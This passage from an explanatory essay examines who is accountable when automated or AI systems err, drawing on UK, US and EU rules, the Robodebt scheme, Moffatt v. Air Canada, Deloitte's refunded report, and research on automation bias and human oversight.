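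*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties because the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. A vendor can warn handlers not to trust every estimate, but it cannot reduce the number of claims they must close each day. The paper also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Awareness may not be enough, since many participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues recognised that an adviser was unreliable but still followed it.

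UK financial regulation emphasises named individuals more. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has applied its *Model risk management principles for banks* since May 2024. Banks within their scope must give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk from weak models. They include qualitative outputs as model outputs, so unlike SR 26-2, they do not exclude language models.

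Those principles do not apply to insurers, but the UK's senior managers regime does. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An outdated price table would not prove this, though ignoring three warnings from the risk function would be much harder to defend.

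| Rules | Do they cover language models? | Are they binding? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (SR 26-2) | No | No | People in roles that the bank defines |
| OCC examiner framework | Yes | No | Executives and owners whom the bank may name |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, in high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | The provider and the deployer |
| UK model risk principles | Potentially | They set supervisory expectations for some banks | A senior manager |
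| UK senior managers regime | Yes, as part of any business area | Yes | The senior manager for that area |

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than human review of each decision. But a named person accountable for an AI system may not understand it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, while 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

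### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used automated data-matching to find people who might have received too much welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result conflicted with what the person had reported at the time, they had to disprove it, sometimes with years-old payslips.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claimed benefits only while out of work. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of

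13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850,

although the person owed nothing.

The system calculated debts with ordinary arithmetic and no AI. It would probably not count as a model under SR 26-2, which shows the danger of judging a system by its sophistication. Having a person approve each debt might not have helped, because an officer who checked only the calculation would have found it correct. The error was the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

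A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the law. Members of an appeals tribunal later overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the government neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped the scheme. The lawyers and tribunal members had expertise and independence but could not force a change to the whole scheme.

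In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Australian government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful. It repaid the money it had collected on such debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a class action settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Personal responsibility was harder to settle. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but only those still employed could face workplace penalties. The compensation came from public funds.

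### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the website, the airline did not give such refunds after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused the refund.

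The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in February 2024. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

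The case decided only one customer's compensation. It is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and it did not cover whether a software supplier should reimburse the airline or which employee should have checked the chatbot's answers. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the advice directly. If a claims handler relies on a wrong estimate, the customer may never see it and so be unable to point to it as Moffatt did.

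### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in *Amato*, a court case about Robodebt.

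A corrected version published in October disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, in some of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The refund settled a commercial dispute over faulty work. Neither organisation's review had caught false references that an outside reader could find by looking them up. No court decided what care a consultant owes when it uses AI, or whether the department should have checked the references before publishing the report. The refund also does not show that the errors led anyone to make a worse decision.

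### Blame and false reassurance

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

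One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to think it was closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still blamed the operators. The burst-pipe handler could be blamed in the same way, since the claims system records the handler as the person who chose £35,000 and the screen does not show how old the prices are.

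Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens. Operators also make real mistakes. To judge whether blame is fair, a reviewer has to establish what the person could see, what they could change and how much time they had. A handler who ignored a clear warning about old prices would deserve more of the blame than the burst-pipe handler, who received no warning.

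Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many allow governments to use an algorithm as long as a person can review or override it. Green argues that people generally cannot provide this oversight, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and often override it in the wrong cases. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed tool seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who adopted it to the staff who use it.

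Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the tool. Green does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the human reviewer.

The evidence for Green's first claim is mixed. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than an algorithm, but the child-protection teams studied by Grimon and Mills probably did better than one. Oversight can therefore work, but an organisation should not assume that it does.

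The second claim could hold even where oversight partly works. If a reviewer catches 30% of serious errors, managers may approve a tool they would have rejected had they known the other 70% would get through. Green does not measure how often this happens. The argument also concerns governments, whose decisions people often cannot avoid, and applies less directly to an insurer's internal estimates.

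### When a named person helps

The best reply to these criticisms is that naming a person can help an organisation correct mistakes if that person has real authority and the evidence to use it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested part of this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid than students who were not accountable.

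*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of earlier research, found that accountability encourages careful thinking mainly under certain conditions. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy and examine how people reached the decision, not just the result. A handler who knows that the claims director wants everyone to use the tool may learn to agree with the tool's advice.

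People who are blamed only for overrides have a reason to follow the tool even when their own judgement is better. Suppose a claims handler disagrees with the tool on ten claims and would set a better reserve on six of them. Overriding all ten leaves four worse reserves, each with the handler's reason attached, while following the tool leaves six that the handler can attribute to the software. A handler who wants to avoid blame will follow the tool, so the insurer should review accepted advice by the same standard as overrides.

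Someone also has to have the authority to correct an error at its source. The burst-pipe handler could have corrected one reserve by £5,000, but only the tool owner could replace the price table and prevent a total shortfall of £10 million. Handlers therefore need a way to report a suspected fault, and the tool owner needs a deadline for responding and the power to suspend the estimates. If 2,000 claims arrive evenly over the year, about 40 come in each week, so stopping the estimates after one week would limit the shortfall to about £200,000.
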